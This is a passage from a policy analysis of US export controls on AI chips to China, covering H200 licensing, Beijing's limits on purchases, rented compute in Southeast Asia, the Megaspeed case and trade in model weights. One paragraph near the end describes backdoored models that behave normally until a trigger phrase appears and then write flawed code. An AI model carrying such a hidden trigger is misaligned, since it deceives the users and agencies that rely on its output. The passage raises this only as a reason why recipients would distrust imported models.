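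The laboratory can detect when an exporter ships a better chip than it declared, but there is no comparable check after delivery. The bureau may check the certifications by any method it chooses, but only companies make the promises about use. The rule does not require any commitment from the Chinese government.

The 25% charge is a separate measure, which White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes as a tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that importers cannot reclaim it when they re-export the chips. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States, where the government collects the tariff and the laboratory does its tests. The rule reinforces this route, because the bureau still presumes it will refuse shipments to China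 from anywhere else.

### What happened to the H200s

Nvidia first hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200. Early in 2026 they allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s (LexisNexis' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*). But the companies did not order the approved chips, and a national security review by the US State Department delayed the American licences.

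By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that none had yet received one. This time the delay came from China, where companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

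Beijing then relaxed its position a little. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

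On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended 25 October and had stopped shipping them. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. The US government had not withdrawn its permission for the sales, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy to change (International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*).

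The reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed chips. CNA's source said a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in October, three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price of roughly $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost over $22 billion. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the stockpile figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, may be too high. Financial Express adds that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, so the number of H200s could be even lower than 64,000.

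Two days after Nvidia's announcement, a House committee published the licence data. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips by 11 May, out of more than 3.4 million that the two companies had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so these quantities can be compared with ChinaTalk's April estimate that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

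| Quantity | Chips | As a share of China's compute in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | over 3,400,000 | 121% |
| The United States approved | 879,868 | 31% |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong, November | 600,000 | 21% |
| China approved for three companies, early 2026 | over 400,000 | 14% |
| China's reported limit, July | under 200,000 | under 7% |
| Nvidia's quarterly sales, at $37,500 a chip | about 64,000 | 2% |

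The American government would thus have allowed Chinese compute to increase substantially, but the chips that Nvidia appears to have been paid for made little difference to it.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Ten days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia of selling China nearly a million advanced chips, which is close to the number approved but far above the reported deliveries of H200s. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Reports of the hearing mention no plan to resume shipments.

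### Why did Beijing limit its own purchases?

The United States allowed AI chip sales to China, but China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia's halt, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch (The Vanguard USA (2026)). American delays can explain the lack of orders in February, but not the stockpile in Hong Kong in November. This differs from the usual theories of trade between rivals, in which the seller hesitates to strengthen the buyer and the buyer takes whatever it can get.

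Lack of demand was not the reason either. The tripling of server prices shows that Chinese companies, unlike their government, badly wanted the chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price above $35 billion.

Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reviews the arguments in official Chinese media and in commentary from sources close to policymakers. Supporters of buying foreign chips argue that China has the engineers and companies to use AI widely but too few advanced chips, so its developers train models slowly and cannot serve as many users. The financial newspaper *Securities Times* acknowledged that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better for heavy training.

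Opponents worry most about depending on a supplier that might stop selling. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 without warning, after Chinese companies had built systems around it. When the administration allowed sales again, the Chinese government told companies to stop buying. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that this left about 700,000 chips intended for China idle. In December 2025 the state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that temporarily relaxing the restrictions could not repair the distrust that erratic American policy had caused.

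They also want to protect the domestic chip industry. Chinese chipmakers need large orders and demanding customers who find the faults in their products, and imports would take away some of both. Software makes the problem worse, because programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, are expensive to move to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A company that buys Nvidia chips for speed today may find it harder to leave Nvidia later.

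Security is another objection. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that might allow surveillance or remote shutdown, which Nvidia denied. The American conditions on the H200 probably strengthened this suspicion. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, Beijing reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory. This detour let Washington test and tax the chips, but it made them less attractive to the buyer. Lists of remote users have a similar drawback, since the American government can learn from them who some of China's AI developers are.

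Published commentary is only indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but China's policy fits it well. Allowing some H200s for training while reserving inference for Chinese chips relieves the worst shortage and preserves a large market for Huawei.

The refusal also makes sense in terms of relative gains, provided that the theory covers both states. Powell and Fearon were concerned with exchanges that change bargaining power later, and a buyer can lose bargaining power too. Suppose that imported chips bring China a benefit b in every quarter that sales continue, and that h is the chance in each quarter that Washington ends them. Afterwards China is worse off by x per quarter than if it had never bought, because its own industry has developed more slowly. (The cost x is net of the value of the chips it keeps.) With d as the weight on the next quarter, buying is worthwhile only if

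**b > dhx/(1 − d).**

With d = 0.9 and a 5% chance of a cutoff each quarter, the benefit must be at least 45% of x. If the chance rises to 20%, the benefit must be at least 1.8 times x. So the less China trusts American policy, the better the chips have to be. The formula treats the damage as permanent, which exaggerates it if Chinese chipmakers can recover quickly.

Economists call the effect of a sale on the seller's national security a security externality, because the price does not include it. Alibaba's purchase has a similar effect on China. Alibaba gets all of the extra speed but bears only a small part of the damage if the country becomes dependent. The buyer's government may therefore also have to restrain companies that ignore these effects.

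### How much would unlimited sales narrow the gap?

The most detailed estimate of what the United States could lose by selling comes from the Institute for Progress, which published it just as the decision became public. It compares the AI compute made in 2026 that each country would obtain. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 exports, the advantage would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. (The body of the analysis gives the lower end as 1.3.)

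The calculation starts from production by Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which are short of processors and high-bandwidth memory. The Institute for Progress estimated that their output would be only 1 to 2% of American production in 2026, assuming that the United States and its allies kept their controls on chipmaking equipment. It then added imports under nine scenarios. Each assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as an earlier analysis had assumed it would spend on Blackwells, but get only 70% as much training compute for the money. Chinese subsidies would provide up to $15 billion, and smugglers would bring in some Blackwells. In some scenarios, producing H200s for China would also reduce the factory capacity available to make Blackwells for American customers.

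Part of the wide range comes from number formats. A Blackwell B300 calculates three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but less precisely. The H200 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. After unrestricted sales, American developers' advantage is 2.1 to 6.7 times if they learn to train well with 4-bit numbers and 1.3 to 4.0 times if they don't.

For the same money, Nvidia's Blackwell systems outperform the older H200 at inference by much less than the advertised factor of 30, which is why the H200 could close so much of the gap. The Institute for Progress attributes a factor of 2 to the number format, 3.5 to a comparison with poorly networked H200s, and 2.5 to Blackwell's higher price. Dividing 30 by all three leaves an advantage of about 1.7, though it could be as much as 5 for large models that must respond quickly. For training, China would pay roughly 50% more for an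 H200 cluster than an American developer would pay for an equally powerful one.

These estimates assume sales without a cap, so they are an upper limit and not a forecast of sales under the January rule, let alone of the sales Beijing allowed. They compare the new chips each country gets in one year, not the total it owns, and they leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 2025 estimate may overstate how competitive the H200 is now, because Nvidia has since introduced another generation, Vera Rubin. A fourfold advantage in compute also does not mean models four times as good. Even so, China can make so few chips that large imports would quickly improve its position.

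### Should the United States sell?

The commercial case for selling to China looks weaker now than when Huang was lobbying for it. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales was about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government would have collected about $600 million. Nvidia already has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. H200s and Blackwells use much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, so some of the revenue from China probably replaces sales elsewhere. This would change if demand outside China fell.

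Advocates attach more importance to keeping Chinese developers on American software. When the January rule came out, Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). This is plausible because leaving CUDA is hard, and Chinese opponents of buying American chips fear the same outcome. But Washington cannot ensure it alone, because if Beijing allows Nvidia chips only for some training and directs other work to Huawei, Chinese companies have to learn the domestic software anyway.

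Advocates also hope that sales will slow China's efforts to replace American chips. That depends on what limits Huawei's growth. If it lacks customers, each Nvidia chip sold to China deprives Huawei of revenue and experience. But if it lacks factories and memory, it already sells everything it can make, so imported chips add to China's compute without slowing Huawei.

In 2026 the evidence favours the second view. Chinese buyers were paying three times the earlier price for H200 servers, which they would probably not have done if domestic chips could meet their needs. The H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in late 2025, and Huawei did not plan to match it until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to increase its output of Huawei processors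 about 2.75 times during 2026. Even that would leave China far short of demand, and Beijing would have good reason to keep expanding production whether or not it bought American chips.

Sales might still slow the improvement of Huawei's software, which depends on skilled users. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips after the Chinese government pressed it to use them, and Huawei presumably learns something from each such attempt. The Institute for Progress replies that the government will make leading developers help Huawei regardless of sales. Beijing seems less sure that imports are harmless, as TrendForce reports fears there that large-scale purchases would weaken the domestic industry. If Huawei overcomes its manufacturing problems, its progress will depend more on having customers, which would strengthen this argument for selling.

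Opponents argue that the American lead in compute is worth more than the revenue from chip sales. More compute allows more experiments, more developers and wider use of AI, and that advantage may grow as AI systems do more of the research. Opponents also point to military use. Of the approved chips, 272,000 (31%) were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as having military ties. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called the proportion "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*).

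The timing weakens that criticism. Only Tencent, with 150,000 chips or 17% of the total, was on the list when the department approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, quickly withdrew the listing, and restored it in June. The department also approved only 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted. A company's place on the list does not show that the army would use its chips, but the department was still relying on promises from companies whose independence from the army another part of the government doubted.

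### Can a capped sale enforce itself?

Suppose China promises to use imported chips only for civilian purposes, and the United States stops deliveries if it discovers a violation. Whether China has reason to comply then depends on how long military use can stay hidden and how much the chips already delivered are still worth. The January rule does little about either. Testing ends before export, and a chip may be switched from shopping recommendations to intelligence analysis without leaving its building, so military use could go undetected for years.

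It seems natural that a smaller sale would be easier to enforce, but the condition does not support this by itself. Take the textbook payoffs and let m be the size of the sale, with m = 1 as the original case. If every benefit is proportional to the number of chips, then P = 1, C = 1 + 2m, T = 1 + 4m and A = am, where a is the lasting gain in the original case. The fraction in the condition becomes

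**(T − C)/(T − P − A) = 2m/(4m − am) = 2/(4 − a).**

The size of the sale does not affect how likely China is to comply, because halving the sale halves both what China gains by cheating and what it loses when deliveries stop. A cap still limits the damage to the United States if China cheats, which is a good reason to have one.

The result changes if the United States can add a penalty that does not shrink with the sale, such as a tariff on other goods. With a penalty of 1 per quarter, a = 2 and d = 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is 3.8 quarters for the full sale, where the fraction is 2/3, and 6.6 quarters for half the sale, where the fraction is 1/2. Without the penalty, no lag is short enough for either sale. A cap therefore helps enforcement only when the seller has something else to withhold in the rest of the relationship.

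The seller's threat to stop deliveries weakens as the buyer's stock of chips grows, even if the buyer has complied throughout. After a year of equal quarterly deliveries, the next one would increase the stock by a quarter, but after three years it would add only a twelfth. Old chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, which slows this weakening, but more deliveries of the same ageing H200 do little to reverse it.

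The United States has to meet the condition as well. China would notice immediately if the chips stopped arriving, so the lag is close to zero and the condition reduces to C ≥ P + A. Here A is the lasting advantage the United States would have over a customer whose own industry had fallen behind. If China became as dependent on American chips as supporters of sales hope, A would grow, and Washington would be more tempted to cut China off or demand concessions. Beijing keeps that advantage small by rationing imports, though both countries then gain less from the trade.

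## Is renting out compute easier to sustain than selling chips?

A provider that rents out chips keeps its leverage over time, unlike a seller. A Chinese company that has rented chips in Malaysia for three years still owns none of them, and it would lose as much computing power if cut off in the third year as in the first. The provider can also act quickly, because it already logs who uses its chips and can close an account without recovering any goods. In the compliance condition, renting shortens the detection lag and lowers the lasting gain.

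But these advantages belong to the company that runs the data centre, which is often neither American nor Chinese. In a typical arrangement, Nvidia's chips go to an operator in Southeast Asia, which rents them to a Chinese customer. The US government cannot close that customer's account itself, so it has to persuade or threaten the operator, or get help from the host country's government.

### What remains after access ends

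A customer that only runs models on rented chips loses most of the benefit when access ends. It keeps the answers it has already received, which may include intelligence reports or text for training another model, but it needs other chips to get more. If it uses the rented chips to serve the public, its users notice the cutoff immediately. A customer that trains a model on rented chips can copy the weights to its own computers and still have them after access ends.

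How much this matters depends on how quickly the model loses its value. Take the textbook payoffs again, with d = 0.9 per quarter, and suppose that whatever the cheater keeps is worth 2 per quarter when cooperation ends. The rates at which models lose value here are illustrative, and the chips lose half their value every 1.43 years, as before:

| What the cheater keeps | Longest tolerable lag, in quarters |
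|---|---|
| Nothing, because it only ran models | 6.6 |
| A model whose value halves every six months | 5.2 |
| A model whose value halves every year | 4.4 |
| Chips alone | 3.9 |
| Chips and a model whose value halves every six months | 2.0 |
| A model that never loses value | none |

A buyer of chips can keep both the chips and the models it trains on them, while a renter keeps only the models. In this example, renting for training therefore raises the tolerable lag from 2.0 to 5.2 quarters. The advantage of renting shrinks if the customer uses its old model to build a better one, because the old model then loses value more slowly. The advantage grows if the customer has too few chips at home to run the model widely.

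A half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one, so a provider that discovers a forbidden training run early can prevent most of the gain from it. However, a customer given three months' notice that it will lose access has a strong reason to finish training and copy the weights before then.

Renting also looks riskier to the customer, and safer to the supplier, because the customer keeps no chips after a cutoff. The earlier formula for whether China should buy chips subtracts the value of the chips China keeps from the damage caused by a cutoff. A renter has nothing to subtract. If keeping the chips would have offset a third of the damage, renting makes the net damage 50% larger, so the benefit needed to justify the risk also rises by 50%.

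Long contracts offer some protection. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to Tan. Such a contract may stop a provider from switching to a customer who pays more, but it can't stop the US government from intervening. With a long contract, the provider could also lose years of income if the customer is cut off.

### Who is the customer?

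A fast cutoff is useful only if the provider knows whom to cut off. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company that conceals its owner, or use a virtual private network to hide its location. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

A cloud provider can know a customer's name without knowing what the customer is computing. Providers are technically able to monitor the work on their machines but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. The same servers could hold a bank's customer records and a developer's unreleased model, and closer checks would expose these along with any forbidden work.

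Customers can also choose a provider that is harder for the American government to monitor. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in the United States as well as in other countries, yet they seem to have relied mainly on Southeast Asia. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that the American government has more power to collect intelligence at home. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

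### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody publishes a complete count of these rentals. ChinaTalk estimated in April that they amount to about a million H100-equivalents, which implies 36% of China's compute. The Institute for Progress projected 24% for the end of 2026. If ChinaTalk's figures for China's other sources are right, a 24% share would be about 570,000 H100-equivalents, little more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate. The different dates may explain some of the gap, since rentals' share falls as Chinese factories produce more chips.

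Known contracts account for only a small part of either estimate. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan are Nvidia B200s, with the processing power of about 34,000 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia add about 5,000 H100 equivalents if they are also B200s. The two contracts make up about 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate, or 7% of the lower one. Both estimates therefore depend heavily on inference about undisclosed deals.

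The range still suggests that a complete cutoff would deprive China of roughly a quarter to a third of its compute, at least until it found replacements. That would be a severe penalty, but it would fall on companies that had kept to their contracts as well as any that had cheated.

### Megaspeed

The largest known intermediary is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Its links to Nvidia's chief executive became a scandal in November 2026. Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Thairath Online cites customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showing that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, which American companies could not sell to China.

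Megaspeed rented many of these chips to Alibaba. At the time, the industry generally understood that American rules allowed this as long as the chips stayed outside China. According to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, and the providers pledged some of their assets to Apex in return. The source said that such prepayments are common. But if the pledged assets included chips, Apex might have had a claim on them if a provider failed to deliver, which would make renting harder to distinguish from owning.

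The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed moved chips into China. Crypto News Navigator, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed's imports did not appear to match the chips running in its known data centres. *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that American officials visited a data centre of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in September 2024 and found some chips still in boxes. The officials suspected the chips might be going to China but had no firm proof. Unopened boxes could also mean construction was behind schedule.

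No court has ruled on any of this. The US criminal investigation of Megaspeed has not led to charges, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and in 2025 Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion and no Chinese shareholders. American officials claim that a former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which China calls groundless.

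On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List because it judged that they might help chips reach forbidden buyers. A listing requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said it would challenge it.

The response was slow, even though the main attraction of this kind of trade is that it can be cut off quickly. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, at least 22 months before the listing. In the textbook example, the longest tolerable lag is 20 months, even if the cheater keeps nothing. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed sooner, in June 2025, but that did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

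Part of the delay came from disagreement within the American government. Bessent said the Treasury had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, and on 13 November he publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not acted. Diplomacy may also have contributed. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, the department had added no one to the list since October 2025. It had held off listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Delaying penalties to protect a truce gives companies less reason to fear breaking the rules.

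The listing makes new American exports to Megaspeed very difficult, but the chips already in Malaysia can keep running. The Malaysian government said it would tell data centres there not to host or serve any of the seven companies. If it enforces that instruction, it will do more to end existing rentals than the American listing could by itself.

### The rule of November 2026

A week before the listing, the Commerce Department announced a broader rule on rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the bureau collects comments and considers changes. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre gives Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of compute. The rule also covers access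 by companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, and by foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in any of these places.

The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the combined TPP of all the chips these companies have access to. That is 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, or 334 B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Tencent's contract in Japan is about 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's cluster is about seven times if it consists of B200s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

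The bureau adds up chips across data centres that share work over a network, but not across unconnected ones. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. This would help more with running models than with training them, because separate clusters can answer separate questions, while training one large model requires the chips to exchange results constantly. The threshold is therefore harder to evade for training, which leaves the customer with more than running models does.

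To enforce the limit, the rule makes suppliers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. An American company that wants to sell servers to a data centre in Thailand, for example, must ask what checks the data centre makes on its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when an intermediary uses the compute to train or supply models for a restricted company.

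The licensing duty continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre that served only local customers later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, its operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold "face future export restrictions" if they miss the 90-day deadline for a licence. That penalty matters much less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to expand. The 90 days also give Chinese customers time to finish training and copy their models.

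A separate licence requirement now covers advanced chips sent to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces its own requirement, with an exception for approved organisations.

The rule has two main exemptions:

- **American companies.** They can bring chips into the five countries without a licence if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. The reports must include the product, quantity, users and ultimate owners. If an American company then rents the chips to Chinese customers, the threshold of 12 million TPP still applies.
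- **Recommendation systems.** Data centres can provide compute for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. They must report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content.

The exemption for recommendation systems is hard to enforce through workload checks. A data centre's owner can promise that a Chinese retailer uses the centre's chips only to rank products, but the same chips could also train a language model. The rule does not similarly distinguish between training advanced models and running them. The bureau reviews licences case by case, so it could approve compute for running models more readily, but the rule does not require this.

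The bureau also says that part of the restriction dates from 2023, and that exporters have needed a licence since then if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. This surprised many companies, because the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had also told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing activities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable".

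Nvidia seems to have prepared for this interpretation. Earlier in November, it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. But reinterpreting an old rule weakens the incentive to comply, because an operator that followed the bureau's advice in 2024 may now be told it was breaking the law, and may reasonably doubt that following today's advice will protect it.

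### The Remote Access Security Act

The bureau may also have lacked the authority to issue parts of the rule. Its powers come from a 2018 law on exports, but a Chinese customer who rents a chip in Malaysia doesn't receive the chip. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to settle the question, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. If a court overturned the rule, Washington would be without its main means of cutting off rented compute until Congress acted.

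The bill would treat remote access to controlled chips as an export. The bureau could then require cloud companies to verify their customers and could seek civil or criminal penalties against those that broke the rules. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls.

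Supporters of restricting rentals argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip to a customer who can still use it over the internet. They also think restrictions would strengthen Washington's bargaining position, because Chinese companies would have more reason to want licences for physical chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200 makes that less certain, though Chinese companies might press harder for imports if they could no longer rent.

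Cloud companies object that they would have to do most of the checking, which would raise their costs and drive away customers. The bureau, already short of staff, could not easily take over the work. Some foreign operators might instead buy Chinese chips, which come with fewer conditions. China has too few AI chips to export for this to be an immediate danger, but it would become one if Chinese production caught up with demand at home.

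Host countries also have reason to object, because they would lose revenue and American officials would gain more control over businesses on their territory. Tan cites a projection that the Southeast Asian data-centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Governments there want both American chips and Chinese customers, and the new controls make it harder to have both.

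Malaysia has so far cooperated. Besides its instruction about Megaspeed, it plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is cooperating partly under pressure, because the November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. The threat may speed up checks, but it also gives host countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

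The bill would go further than the November rule by covering data centres in the United States. The rule applies only to chips that leave the country, so a Chinese company can still legally rent a large cluster in Texas. Tan argues for restricting foreign and American rentals at the same time, because restricting only foreign ones would encourage Chinese companies to move their work to America. But American rentals are easier to police, because Washington could order the provider to end access without asking another government and would have more legal power to find out who the customer was. Chinese companies know this, and may prefer to do without the extra compute.

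## Can rivals trade model weights?

A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer by closing the account, but a developer cannot cut off someone who already has a copy of a model's weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at four bits each would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Recipients can remove the developer's safeguards and pass on copies unnoticed.

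A supplier can still set conditions, such as civilian use only or no transfers to third countries. But it will rarely find out if the recipient breaks them, and if it does find out, it cannot take the model back. Unless the supplier can apply some other kind of pressure, it can only respond by withholding the next model.

### What would a cheater lose?

In one possible bargain, one state supplies each new model it develops and the other promises to use the models only for civilian work. In the textbook payoffs, mutual compliance is worth 3 per quarter and no cooperation is worth 1, so an honest recipient gains 2 from the models. Military use adds another 2, which raises the recipient's payoff to 5. If the supplier finds out and stops deliveries, the recipient still has the latest model and can keep using it for both purposes. The lasting gain A therefore starts at 4, twice as high as in the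 examples for chips and rented compute, and at first the cheater loses nothing from being cut off.

If that model kept its value, the cheater would receive 5 per quarter for good while an honest state received 3. Even instant detection would not deter cheating. A deterrent exists only because the model ages while the supplier brings out better ones. With d = 0.9 per quarter, the condition gives these limits:

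| How fast the copied model loses value | Longest tolerable lag, in quarters |
|---|---|
| Halves every three months | 4.7 |
| Halves every six months | 3.5 |
| Halves every year | 1.6 |
| Halves every 18 months or more slowly | none |

American authorities took at least 22 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, in a case involving large shipments of physical chips. If a model's value halves every year, a supplier would have to detect the misuse of a file and respond in less than five months. It is hard to imagine a supplier doing that without inspectors in the recipient's most sensitive buildings.

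A penalty from outside the deal, such as a tariff, would help. A tariff that cost the cheater 1 per quarter would raise the limit for this model from 1.6 quarters to 4.9. But the deal would then depend on the tariff for enforcement, and the two states would need enough other trade for the tariff to cost the cheater that much.

### What makes a copy less valuable?

Models become commercially outdated very quickly. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate from the Stanford AI Index that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Moonshot has been releasing a major model roughly every six months, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

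But a model's market price is a poor guide to its military value. A model that translates intercepted messages well enough today will still do so when its successors are ten times cheaper. Recipients can also improve a model by fine-tuning it. Jin and colleagues compared open-weight models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned, and found that the best of those versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals. The advantage was largest for small models.

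A copy is also of little use without chips to run it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten to hold Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, and many more to serve a large number of users. A supplier that also rented out the chips could withdraw access to them after a violation. If this halved the value of the copied model, the limit for a model whose value halves every year would rise from 1.6 quarters to 4.4. Only the United States could use this leverage, since American recipients of Chinese weights have plenty of chips.

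The recipient may also distrust the model. Nobody can read trillions of weights as they would read a program. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for instance, write code with a hidden flaw. Tests can reveal such behaviour but cannot rule it out. Chinese officials suspected Nvidia of putting backdoors in the H20, and an American agency has similar reasons to be wary of a Chinese model. Running the model on computers with no outside connection would stop it from sending secrets to its developer, but it could still give bad answers.

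This distrust makes a deal less attractive without making it easier to enforce. If the recipient thinks the model is half as useful in every role, the temptation to cheat and the loss from being cut off both fall by half, so the fraction in the compliance condition stays the same.

### Why do Chinese developers give weights away?

Chinese developers were behind the American leaders and needed another way to win customers. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that releasing their model weights openly gained them trust, recognition and users around the world, although it cost them revenue. The shortage of chips probably makes open release more appealing, because a developer that cannot serve the world from its own data centres can let users run the model on theirs.

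The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve of openness. Jin and colleagues found that its policy documents link openness with attracting developers, influencing technical standards and relying less on foreign technology. They compare this approach with Android, which Google used to organise many other companies around a common platform.

These companies benefit from publishing weights whatever Washington does, so they don't need an agreement to keep doing it, but they are also free to stop. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from one Qwen generation in 2024, yet in November 2026 it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

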